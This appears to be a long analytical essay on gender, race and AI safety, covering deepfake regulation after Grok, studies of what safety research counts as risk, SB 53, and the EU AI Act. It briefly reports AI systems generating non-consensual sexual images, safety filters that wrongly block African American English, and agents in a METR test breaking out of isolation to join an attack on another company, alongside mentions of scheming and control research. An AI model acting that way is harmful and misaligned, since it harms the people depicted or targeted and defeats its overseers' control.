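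Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) reported that X claimed to have stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. The UK's data regulator opened its own investigation, as the law firm CMS notes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, and so did the European Commission. By its own account, X changed its product within weeks, but nobody has yet decided whether it broke the law. Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content in October and had still made no finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). According to Vergnolle, the Commission was also undecided in early December.

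Regulating sexual deepfakes in the UK is difficult partly because Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for material that users share with each other. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can investigate the images that appeared on X, but not the separate Grok service for producing them.

Vergnolle's best evidence is for the claim of neglect. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports. It also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X might reply that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed, and the Commission's decision may settle the point.

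### The laws now in force

The table gives the main responses and the time that had passed since Cole's first report.

| Date | Response | Time since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Reddit bans its deepfake forum | 2 months |
| July 2019 | Virginia outlaws sharing sexual deepfakes | 1 year 7 months |
| January 2024 | England and Wales outlaw sharing them | 6 years 1 month |
| May 2025 | A US federal law makes publishing them a crime | 7 years 5 months |
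| February 2026 | England and Wales outlaw making them | 8 years 2 months |
| May 2026 | US platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | 8 years 5 months |
| December 2026 | The EU bans AI systems that make them | 9 years |

The US federal law, the Take It Down Act, explicitly covers AI-generated images (UN News, *When justice fails*, 2026). Shultz and colleagues report that the UK has also adopted a 48-hour rule, while the EU has no fixed deadline for removal. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

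A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, but it covers only certain kinds of online violence, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Generative AI and Gender-Based Violence in Europe*. The EU's ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). Providers of other AI systems must build in safeguards against such use, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

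*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular websites of this kind were still available in the EU the day after the ban began. One day is too soon to judge a law, but many of these sites are small and operate from outside the EU, so regulators may achieve more by pressuring the companies that make them easy to reach. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has started to do this by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms.

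### When AI safety bodies took up the harm

Governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 focused on misuse and loss of control of the most capable models. One of the first day's discussions covered risks to society, including crime and online safety, but the declaration they signed doesn't mention sexual images. The interim *International AI Safety Report*, published six months later, discussed fake compromising images of people. The 2026 edition treats sexual deepfakes as an established misuse of AI that mainly affects women and girls.

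Official AI safety bodies took up the harm more than six years after Cole's article. But hardly any of these bodies existed before the summit, so it makes more sense to say that they overlooked the harm at first and took it up within months.

Some developers acted before the safety bodies did. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it banned sexual content and at first stopped users from uploading realistic faces. In September 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Adobe and Cohere promised the White House that they would test their models for this kind of abuse. But written policies can have little effect. xAI banned pornographic depictions of real people, yet in August 2025 a journalist at *The Verge* reported that its video generator had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift even though the journalist had not asked for nudity. Less than five months later, users began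 using Grok to undress people in images on a large scale.

### Why the laws took so long

The delay was partly due to the limits of the technology. In 2018, convincing fakes were difficult to make and mostly showed celebrities, and Deeptrace had found fewer than 8,000 videos by December. A legislator could reasonably have thought other problems more urgent, and most AI developers had no image generator to test.

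But people were altering sexual photographs long before they had AI. When Parliament outlawed sharing private sexual photographs without consent in England and Wales in 2015, it expressly left out pictures that were sexual only because somebody had altered them. Scotland included altered images in its law in 2016. New South Wales did so in 2017, after a campaign by Noelle Martin, an Australian woman who had found edited sexual pictures of herself online. Both places had laws that could cover sexual deepfakes before Cole wrote about them. England and Wales could have done the same, so the state of the technology doesn't explain why they waited until 2024.

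McGlynn (2026) argues in *New Report on AI Chatbots and Violence Against Women* that people largely ignored early warnings about deepfakes. This is a fair criticism of many legislators and platforms, but it doesn't establish the more specific prediction that reports from marginalised groups get a slower response than equally good reports from others. California, for instance, passed its first laws on sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes on the same day in October 2019.

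An experiment on X allows a fairer comparison. Li Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented women and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. American copyright law makes it expensive for a platform to ignore a copyright complaint, and at the time no federal law did the same for complaints about non-consensual nudity.

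The status of the person complaining seems to matter as well. According to Senator Ted Cruz, a 14-year-old Texan and her mother spent nearly nine months trying to get Snapchat to remove fake nude pictures of her, and the company removed them soon after his office called. This is one case, told by a politician who was promoting a bill, but the pictures hadn't changed, so their content doesn't explain why the company acted when it did.

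Fricker's testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes a hearer disbelieve someone, fits these cases only loosely, though it fits Neeta's family better. X and Snapchat could ignore a complaint without doubting that the images were fake or unwanted, because ignoring it had few consequences for them whether or not they believed it. If that is the main reason for the delay, deadlines and fines should speed up the response even if prejudices don't change. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on X now that the 48-hour rule is in force.

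McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, have since examined how chatbots are changing violence against women and girls. Their warnings are on record before the full effects are known, so researchers will be able to check the mistaken ones as well as the correct ones, which histories of technology rarely allow.

### Two proposals for a gender-aware approach to AI safety

Huang and colleagues propose a framework for AI safety in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They argue that rules from the EU, the United States and China define safety in terms of institutions' priorities and overlook what survivors experience. In Mexico, for example, a pioneering law covers sexual deepfakes, but over 80% of cases go unreported. The framework has five parts:

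- **Alliances** would give feminist groups, local organisations and officials joint control over the rules.
- **Beta-testing** would treat policies as trials to revise in light of what affected people report.
- **Collective rights** would let groups, as well as individuals, demand that a platform take material down.
- **Design justice** would involve marginalised users in designing the systems.
- **Empowerment** would put survivors in charge of policies meant to help them.

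Beta-testing is the easiest part to put into practice. The Digital Rights Foundation's helpline in Pakistan has received more than 20,000 cases of online abuse, and its records could show new kinds of abuse before they appear in official statistics. Collective rights would help people who don't know that images of them exist, or who can't risk complaining in their own name.

The evidence for the framework as a whole is thin. Huang and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, reading policies, campaign documents and news coverage for their assumptions about power. This method can reveal what a policy leaves out, but it can't show that the five parts would reduce abuse, and they don't compare places that adopted such measures with places that didn't. The work is part of a project funded by Google, which employs one of the authors. A broader review by APC, an international network of digital-rights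 groups, compared 24 national and seven international AI governance frameworks and found critical gaps in how they address gender-based violence.

The Victorian Women's Trust, an Australian feminist organisation, has mapped 20 gendered harms from AI, including job losses, online abuse and women's withdrawal from politics. The political researcher Elise Stephenson led the work, which draws on existing statistics and early comments from a group of the Trust's members. The Trust published initial findings in October 2026 and plans a fuller paper for 2027. The main idea is that harms "cascade". For instance, if online abuse drives women out of politics, fewer women will be there to write laws against it. This is plausible, but a map of connections doesn't show how strong each one is, which a government with a limited budget would need to know to decide which to address first.

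The Trust's list includes "unchecked AI action", which covers risks such as AI systems breaking out of test environments and people losing control of financial or national security systems. These are central concerns of AI safety in the narrow sense. The Trust counts them as gendered because men dominate the leadership of AI, though that alone doesn't show that women would suffer more if such a system failed.

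## What AI safety papers, policies and laws count as risk

Silva and Oduro checked the neglect claim in November 2026 using 69,290 papers, almost everything ten AI conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Over those years, papers on AI safety in the narrow sense rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the 4,226 ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

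### Expectations from Sylvia Wynter

The study draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued in 2003 that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he were humanity in general. She called this the "overrepresentation" of Man. In her view, this way of thinking defined Black and Indigenous people as less than human, which helped to justify slavery and colonialism. Silva and Oduro suspect that AI safety repeats the pattern. People who promise to protect humanity have to decide which injuries are catastrophes, and Silva and Oduro expected those in AI safety to class injuries to Black people as mere "bias". They derived three expectations from this and stated what would contradict each one.

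| Expectation | What would contradict it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on race stays out of the conferences where safety research appears | It grows there alongside safety research | 55% of the 254 race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all papers |
| Safety research relies on measurements of models | Safety papers study people and deployed systems about as often as ethics papers do | 1.1% of safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers |
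| Researchers describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem | They describe it in safety terms | 3 of the 254 papers used safety terms |

All three expectations held. This confirms the pattern but supports Wynter's explanation of it less strongly, because a more ordinary explanation predicts the same results. Researchers who study discrimination had their own conferences and vocabulary before safety research took off in 2023, and academics tend to publish where people already know their subject. Favouring Wynter's explanation would require evidence that the ordinary one doesn't predict, such as reviewers of safety papers rejecting work on race more often than equally good work on other harms. Silva and Oduro also accept Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the field has intellectual roots in eugenics, but their counts don't test it.

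As safety research grew, the number of race-focused ethics papers also rose, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025. Their share of accepted papers increased from about one in 410 to one in 290.

### How much the definitions decide

A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. A second model dropped papers in which ethics or safety was only a side issue, then coded the rest in detail. Under the sorting rules, research on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.

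A rule like this can produce a finding by itself. Suppose a paper shows that a chatbot's safety filter blocks harmless messages in African American English. If the model classifies the paper as ethics, the safety group has one fewer paper about race, regardless of what its authors thought they were studying. Silva and Oduro concede this and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the sorting, but only one fully avoids the problem.

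The first measure, how often safety papers mention race, depends on the sorting because it counts only the papers that the rules left in the safety group. The best evidence comes from 91 safety papers that evaluate how harmful or trustworthy models are. This category includes biased outputs, so the rules allowed papers about race, but none of the 91 gave race more than a passing mention.

For the second measure, the model recorded whether each race-focused abstract described racial harm in the language of safety, ethics, both or neither. Although this was a separate question, the instructions stated which group the paper was in, which could have influenced the model's answer. It is also hard to write about racial bias without words such as "bias" and "fairness", which are typical of ethics papers. A few papers are more convincing than the count. They found that safety tools, such as filters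 for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, yet they presented the problem as one of ethics.

The third measure is where race-focused papers appear. It is the most independent of the three, because the conferences chose their papers without using Silva and Oduro's definitions.

| Conferences | Papers accepted | Race-focused papers | Race-focused per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on ethics and society | 1,708 | 139 | 81 |
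| Three on language processing | 14,605 | 85 | 5.8 |
| Four on machine learning | 52,977 | 30 | 0.6 |

The four machine learning conferences publish most of the safety research and hardly any research on race. Fewer than 1% of their 3,307 safety and ethics papers focused on race. Their ethics papers have little to do with race either, and almost half of those at two of the conferences were about privacy. The lack of research on race therefore seems to be a problem with machine learning conferences in general as much as with safety research.

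A different definition of safety would change the totals substantially. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted many of the same papers. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled safety, Silva and Oduro's first model put only 27% in safety, about 10% in ethics, and the rest in reliability or general machine learning.

The models read only titles and abstracts, so a paper that tests a filter on African American English in its fifth section, without mentioning it in the abstract, doesn't count. One of the labels is also weak. To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had another model code a sample of the papers again. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was a real goal of a paper. But most papers passed this test, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

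κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The totals of 2,182 and 4,226 are therefore rough. The label for naming Black communities was much more reliable (κ = 0.91).

Another problem with the 11% figure for harm to people is that the coding rules did not count catastrophic risk on its own. An abstract warning that AI could kill millions of people would therefore count as mentioning no harm to anyone. This rule probably explains little of the gap between safety and ethics papers, because few of the safety papers were about catastrophes.

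### The missing catastrophes

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about the dangers the field is best known for. Fourteen studied scheming and deception, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people in charge of it. Eleven tested for dangerous capabilities, two studied ways to control a model that might be working against its developers, and one studied biological weapons.

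Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the most common subject, covered by 35% of the papers. Another 19% covered red teaming, and 18% covered training models to behave as intended. More than a third of all the safety abstracts described no harm.

Most of the papers are about models and mention no victims of any kind, which complicates the argument from Wynter. If safety researchers ignored harm to Black people because they cared only about catastrophes that would reach the powerful, their papers should often describe those catastrophes.

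The 1.3% figure probably understates how much of the whole field's work is about catastrophe. Each paper had only one main subject, so a study that looks inside a model for signs of deception could count as interpretability. Companies and government institutes also publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in reports rather than conference papers. But the share would have to be far higher for catastrophe to be the main subject of published safety research.

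If most safety papers are about tools, researchers could often include marginalised groups without changing what they study. A team that tests a filter on 1,000 messages in standard English could add African American English versions of those messages and compare the error rates.

### Other counts of the same field

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, seem to contradict Silva and Oduro. They searched for keywords in papers from leading AI conferences and in seven companies' model documentation, from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech was one of the two largest safety topics in the papers, well ahead of malicious use, and developers' documents had covered it from the start. By their count, the neglected harms were those to users' minds. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health, such as losing skills by relying on a chatbot.

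Much of the contradiction comes from different labels for fairness research. Chalkidis and Søgaard count it as safety research, while Silva and Oduro count most of it as ethics. Their ethics group includes 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, so AI researchers as a whole have not ignored the subject. But only 77 papers in the whole collection named Black communities, and more than half of the race-focused papers referred to racial or ethnic minorities in general without saying which.

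Keyword counts can also make a topic look more common than it is. Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword list for fairness includes "representation", which in machine learning usually means how a model encodes its data. They used narrower terms for the conference papers, but there were too many matches to check by hand.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety research is much broader than its reputation for worrying about human extinction. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. The largest group was about noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on superintelligent machines escaping control. Their search terms included "robust", so they were bound to find many papers on noisy data and unusual inputs. All eight of their risk types describe how a system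 can fail, for example through an attack or poor monitoring, and none describes who gets hurt. Research could therefore cover all eight and still overlook discrimination.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2023) studied the AI safety community as well as its publications. They describe a close-knit group whose members share methods, funding sources and a commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks. Newcomers learn which problems matter partly through student groups, competitions and prizes. This description fits the field's reputation better than the conference papers do, partly because much of the community's discussion takes place on internet forums, which none of these counts include.

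Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom. Their finding that 83% of collaborations stayed within one tradition needs a qualification, because 51% of the authors in their network had published work that mixed the two, and the figure seems to leave these authors out. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' with other ethics authors. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, that implies 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

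(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%,

which is exactly their figure, with no room for the mixed authors. The divide is real among specialists, since random pairing would give only about 50%, but half of the authors don't fall neatly on either side of it.

Roytburg and Miller have weaker evidence that the links between safety and ethics researchers are fragile. The best-connected 5% of researchers lie on 88% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. But when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86%. So the 88% mostly reflects a few researchers having many co-authors, which is true in most fields.

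All these counts give every paper the same weight, although some papers influence the field far more than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that 1,527 company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for 3,578 academic papers. Companies' share of citations was even larger in research on safety and reliability, so their choice of which risks to study influences the field more than the number of their papers suggests.

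### What company policies cover

A frontier safety framework commits a developer to act if a model crosses a threshold. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might have to add safeguards before releasing the model. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks mostly cover the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination.

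They name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends serious cases to an ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, also notes that both frameworks emphasise the risks of particular uses and don't focus only on catastrophe.

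A defender of the other frameworks could say that they are meant for irreversible disasters, and that developers test for bias elsewhere. The documents Chalkidis and Søgaard searched support the second point. But a developer can publish a model's bias score and release the model whatever the score is, whereas a threshold obliges the developer to act when a model reaches it.

Setting a threshold for discrimination would be difficult, because a general-purpose model may treat people fairly when it summarises documents but not when it ranks job applicants. A developer could still set one for a particular use, for example by promising not to offer a model for hiring if swapping the names on otherwise identical applications changed the ranking by more than a stated amount.

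De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to examine how the companies use the word "safety" and what assumptions about power their language contains. The companies mention bias, alongside misuse and existential threats. They describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but leave it unclear who would be held responsible for a particular injury. Google, for example, advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic asked for regulation to be as "surgical" as possible.

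The documents came from the top results of a web search for words such as "trust" and "harm", so they show how companies present themselves, not what their safety teams do. They are also vague about every kind of harm, including catastrophe. That vagueness may still harm marginalised people more, because someone who loses a job because of a biased program usually has less money for a lawsuit than a government or company that suffers a cyberattack.

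Organisations that worry about extinction can also count current harms as risks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies in six areas, including "Current Harms" and "Existential Safety".

The *International AI Safety Report*, which experts from many countries write for governments, also covers a wider range of risks than the company frameworks. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. The January 2025 edition has a section on bias, so Roytburg and Miller are too harsh when they accuse it of largely neglecting bias and fairness. The same criticism would be stronger against the 2026 edition, which keeps the three groups but has no separate section on bias. That edition still covers some harms to marginalised groups, such as sexual deepfakes.

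### California's threshold for catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

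- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Suppose that a health service uses an advanced model to advise people who call about chest pain. The model is worse at recognising heart attacks in women, and as a result one extra woman dies for every 100,000 who call. If 20 million women call in a year, the number of extra deaths is

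20,000,000 × (1 / 100,000) = 200.

The 200 deaths are four times SB 53's figure of 50, but the risk is not catastrophic under the law because each death is a separate incident. Even if all 200 women had died in one incident, it would not qualify, because bad medical advice isn't one of the three things on the law's list.

The definition does not depend on who the victims are. If the model missed heart attacks in men instead, those 200 deaths would also fall outside it. But discrimination nearly always works through many separate decisions, such as a rejected application or a missed diagnosis, so a definition limited to single incidents excludes almost all of it.

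One reason to treat the two kinds of harm differently is that people can often notice scattered harms and correct them along the way, whereas a single disaster may give them no second chance. But no patient could have noticed that the hospital algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Similarly, a caller whose heart attack the model missed would not know that it missed heart attacks more often in women.

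A better defence of SB 53 is that other California laws can cover the harms it leaves out, and leaving a harm out of one law is neglect only if no other law deals with it. The state's rules on automated decisions at work, in force since October 2025, forbid employers from using software that discriminates. However, SB 53 makes developers plan for risks before anyone is hurt, while victims of discrimination usually have to complain afterwards.

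### A feminist reading of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers discrimination, so feminist critics focus on how well it does this. Karagianni (2025), in *Gender in a stereo-(gender)typical EU AI law*, found that the phrase "gender equality" appears only three times in the Act. Two are in the introductory recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, and the third is in an article about voluntary codes of conduct. "Non-discrimination" appears more often. Drawing partly on Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, she argues that the Act treats bias as a technical fault in a system and overlooks the inequalities that produce it.

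Counting phrases is weak evidence about a law, because a duty to prevent discrimination protects women whether or not it mentions gender equality. Karagianni's reading of individual provisions is more useful. The Act bans systems that infer people's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from their bodies or faces. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended including gender, but the Act leaves it out, so the ban doesn't cover programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, like the ones that made so many errors on darker-skinned women.

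The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't require them to check combinations such as race and gender. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 2% of white men, 10% of white women, 10% of Black men and 2% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. The error rate is then 6% for women, for men, for Black people and for white people. Checking gender and race separately would reveal no problem, although white women and Black men face five times the error rate of the others. Karagianni wants the law to require intersectional audits, which would reveal the problem by comparing all four groups.

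European data protection law places extra restrictions on using "special categories" of personal data, which include race but not gender. A developer who wants to test a system for bias can therefore use data on gender more easily than data on race. Karagianni worries that leaving gender out of these categories could impede work against inequality, but for bias testing the omission seems to help. Her criticism that the Act fails to address sexual deepfakes is out of date, because the Act now bans systems for making them.

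### Why numbers carry more weight than experience

In Silva and Oduro's collection, 94% of safety papers relied on automatic measurements of models, fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems, and only 0.4% audited a system. Most ethics papers (69%) also relied on automatic measurements, and fewer than 10% used data from participants.

For *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people who work with technology, most of them in industry, between 2021 and 2023. Many saw ethics as paperwork that delayed the real job of building systems. One engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out how to complete the steps for releasing a product, and her colleagues left the task to her every time after that.

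Another engineer complained that his organisation's form for describing a model's uses and limits was subjective, because if someone else filled it in, "his answer might be different". Some of Widder's interviewees tried to win respect for ethics work by automating it or turning it into scores, with some success. Others raised concerns from their own experience and found that colleagues did not treat them as legitimate.

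This standard disadvantages some people before anyone has checked the facts. A colleague can dismiss someone's experience as personal, whereas a score seems impersonal even though somebody decided what it would measure. The developers of the hospital algorithm, for example, disadvantaged Black patients by choosing to score the cost of patients' care. A patient who said she was sicker than her treatment suggested would have had no score to support her.

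Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice fits some of these cases, but colleagues who demand numbers from everyone can still disadvantage people who can't produce them. Outsiders often lack the data, computing power and training to measure a problem they suspect. If a company investigates only complaints backed by statistics, most of the complaints it investigates will come from researchers and its own staff.

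Widder found some interviewees through other interviewees, and 57 of the 75 were men, so the study can't show how often companies dismiss complaints based on experience, or whether they dismiss women's complaints more often than men's. The engineer's wish for answers that don't depend on the person also has some merit. Twitter's researchers confirmed users' suspicion that its image cropping favoured white faces, but found no support for the complaint that it focused on women's bodies.

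Widder proposes "humble technical practices" rather than rejecting measurement. This means building tools and tests that make their own limits clear. A bias score, for example, might come with a list of the groups and dialects the test left out. That would help readers of the score, but not someone whose complaint never led to a test. A company could address this by treating a credible complaint as a reason to start measuring, instead of expecting the person who complains to provide measurements.

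## Whether these harms belong within AI safety

In the summer of 2023, the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI and began planning the first AI Safety Summit. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) warned that governments were setting research priorities around a technical agenda too narrow for the problem. Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that human rights, social justice and democracy all suffer when nobody restrains people who use digital technology to gain money and influence. "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too," they wrote.

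Some researchers have called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Suppose a welfare office uses a model that judges 99% of claims correctly. Out of 500,000 claims, it gets 5,000 wrong. How much harm these errors do depends on how quickly claimants can appeal and whether the office keeps paying them in the meantime, and testing the model alone can't show either.

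*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach with evidence from engineering disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that its seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation didn't act on the warning signs they had. Accidents can also happen when every part works as intended, as with the hospital algorithm, which predicted costs accurately but underestimated Black patients' needs. A safety engineer would see this as a system failure like any other, with no reason to leave it to a different field.

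People who write about AI safety often cite seat belts and car regulations as models. In *Rethinking AI Safety*, Becerra Sandoval and Jing (2025) use other examples from the road, including the Green Book, a guide that told Black American motorists which hotels, restaurants and garages would serve them. A seat belt could not protect a Black family from being stranded at night in a hostile town, and it was other Black travellers who knew where the danger lay. Becerra Sandoval and Jing conclude that people who live with unsafe systems have the knowledge to design their own protections when official ones fall short.

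The Green Book supports the detection claim for a danger closely tied to the group's own situation. It helped travellers avoid discrimination, but ending that discrimination took laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If AI companies relied on community knowledge instead of fixing their products, they would leave marginalised people to protect themselves.

### Certain harms and conjectural ones

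Critics of AI safety, narrowly defined, often contrast the certainty of present harms with conjecture about catastrophes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Kroll and colleagues go further and entirely reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future inventions.

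The contrast has weakened. In August 2026 the evaluator METR described how hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on another company's systems during a test. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it is evidence of how real systems behave. It also fits Kroll and colleagues' own account of accidents, since it arose from many agents interacting in ways their developer had not planned for. In November, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that Geoffrey Hinton had said nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

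A risk can also deserve attention while it remains unlikely. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. The usual way to show this is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

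0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000.

This figure is an average over two possible outcomes, a 99% chance that nobody dies in this way and a 1% chance that everybody does. It stays large even if the 1% estimate is much too high. At one chance in a thousand, the average is 8 million deaths, and at one in a million it is 8,000.

In the imaginary health service, the model that missed heart attacks in women caused 200 extra deaths in a year. An extinction risk of one in 40 million would give the same expected number of deaths. But a funder also needs to know how many of those deaths its money would prevent. Suppose £10 million could pay either for an audit that would save the 200 women or for research on controlling AI agents. The research would save more expected lives if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 40 million. Nobody could measure so small a change, but the auditors could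 count deaths before and after the audit.

### What the critique disputes

Feminist critics can question the calculation by asking who supplied the 1%. The most quoted estimate comes from a survey of machine learning researchers, whose median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. At 5%, the calculation gives 400 million expected deaths. These researchers know more than most people about AI, but few of them study how societies respond to shocks, and most people in the field are men. They also disagree enormously. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading AI researchers, differ so much that at least one must be fundamentally wrong.

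Asking a wider range of people might raise the estimate, though, because women rate the risks of AI higher than men do in most surveys, including surveys of experts. The objection is a good reason to distrust any precise number, but it gives no reason to think the true probability is close to zero.

Expertise alone can't settle how much risk a society should tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace today's thresholds for acceptable risk to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. They argue that the public should deliberate about how much harm from AI is acceptable. Their argument applies equally to a 1% chance of extinction and to a face-recognition system that wrongly flags one Black woman in ten.

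Critics can also object that the calculation counts only deaths, so a wrongful arrest or a sexual deepfake counts as zero. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a critique from the perspective of poorer countries, quotes one of its authors accusing wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It criticises the usual lists of immediate harms almost as strongly, because they too fail to describe what AI does in poorer countries. Researchers who give priority to present harms therefore still have to decide whose harms to study.

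Finally, critics can dispute how much each death should count, though only an enormous change in weights would reverse the comparison. Someone might think a death caused by discrimination is worse than an accidental one, because society has wronged the victim. If each of the 200 women's deaths counted ten times, the total would be 2,000, still far below 80 million. Realistic doubts about whether the research would work could easily reverse the comparison.

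The critique gives good reasons to doubt the precision of the estimate and to add other harms to the list, but it does not refute the argument that a small chance of killing everyone is serious.

### The argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost anything people can. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their claim that these values are rooted in the eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children.

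Gebru and Torres use the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermists think that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. People such as the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist who promoted the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, link these movements to eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements inherited discriminatory attitudes along with the idea of perfecting humanity. In their view, companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups.

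The obvious reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* compares the argument to calling someone a eugenicist because a distant ancestor was one. A better example is Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist who developed the standard measure of correlation. People who audit algorithms for racial bias routinely use his methods.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan objects to treating the seven TESCREAL movements as one ideology. The label helps show outsiders which assumptions people in Silicon Valley share, but many people accept one of the beliefs without the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Gebru and Torres's label covers both men. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists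 is about factual questions that the history of eugenics can't answer, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction within a few decades.

The origins of an idea can still matter when it depends on values. Philosophers usually define an existential risk as a threat of extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Somebody has to decide what that potential is, and a person whose ideal future contains no disabled people might count their disappearance as progress. Critics therefore have good reason to ask where such ideals came from. But the figure of 80 million expected deaths doesn't depend on any ideal future, because it counts only people who are alive now, including disabled people.

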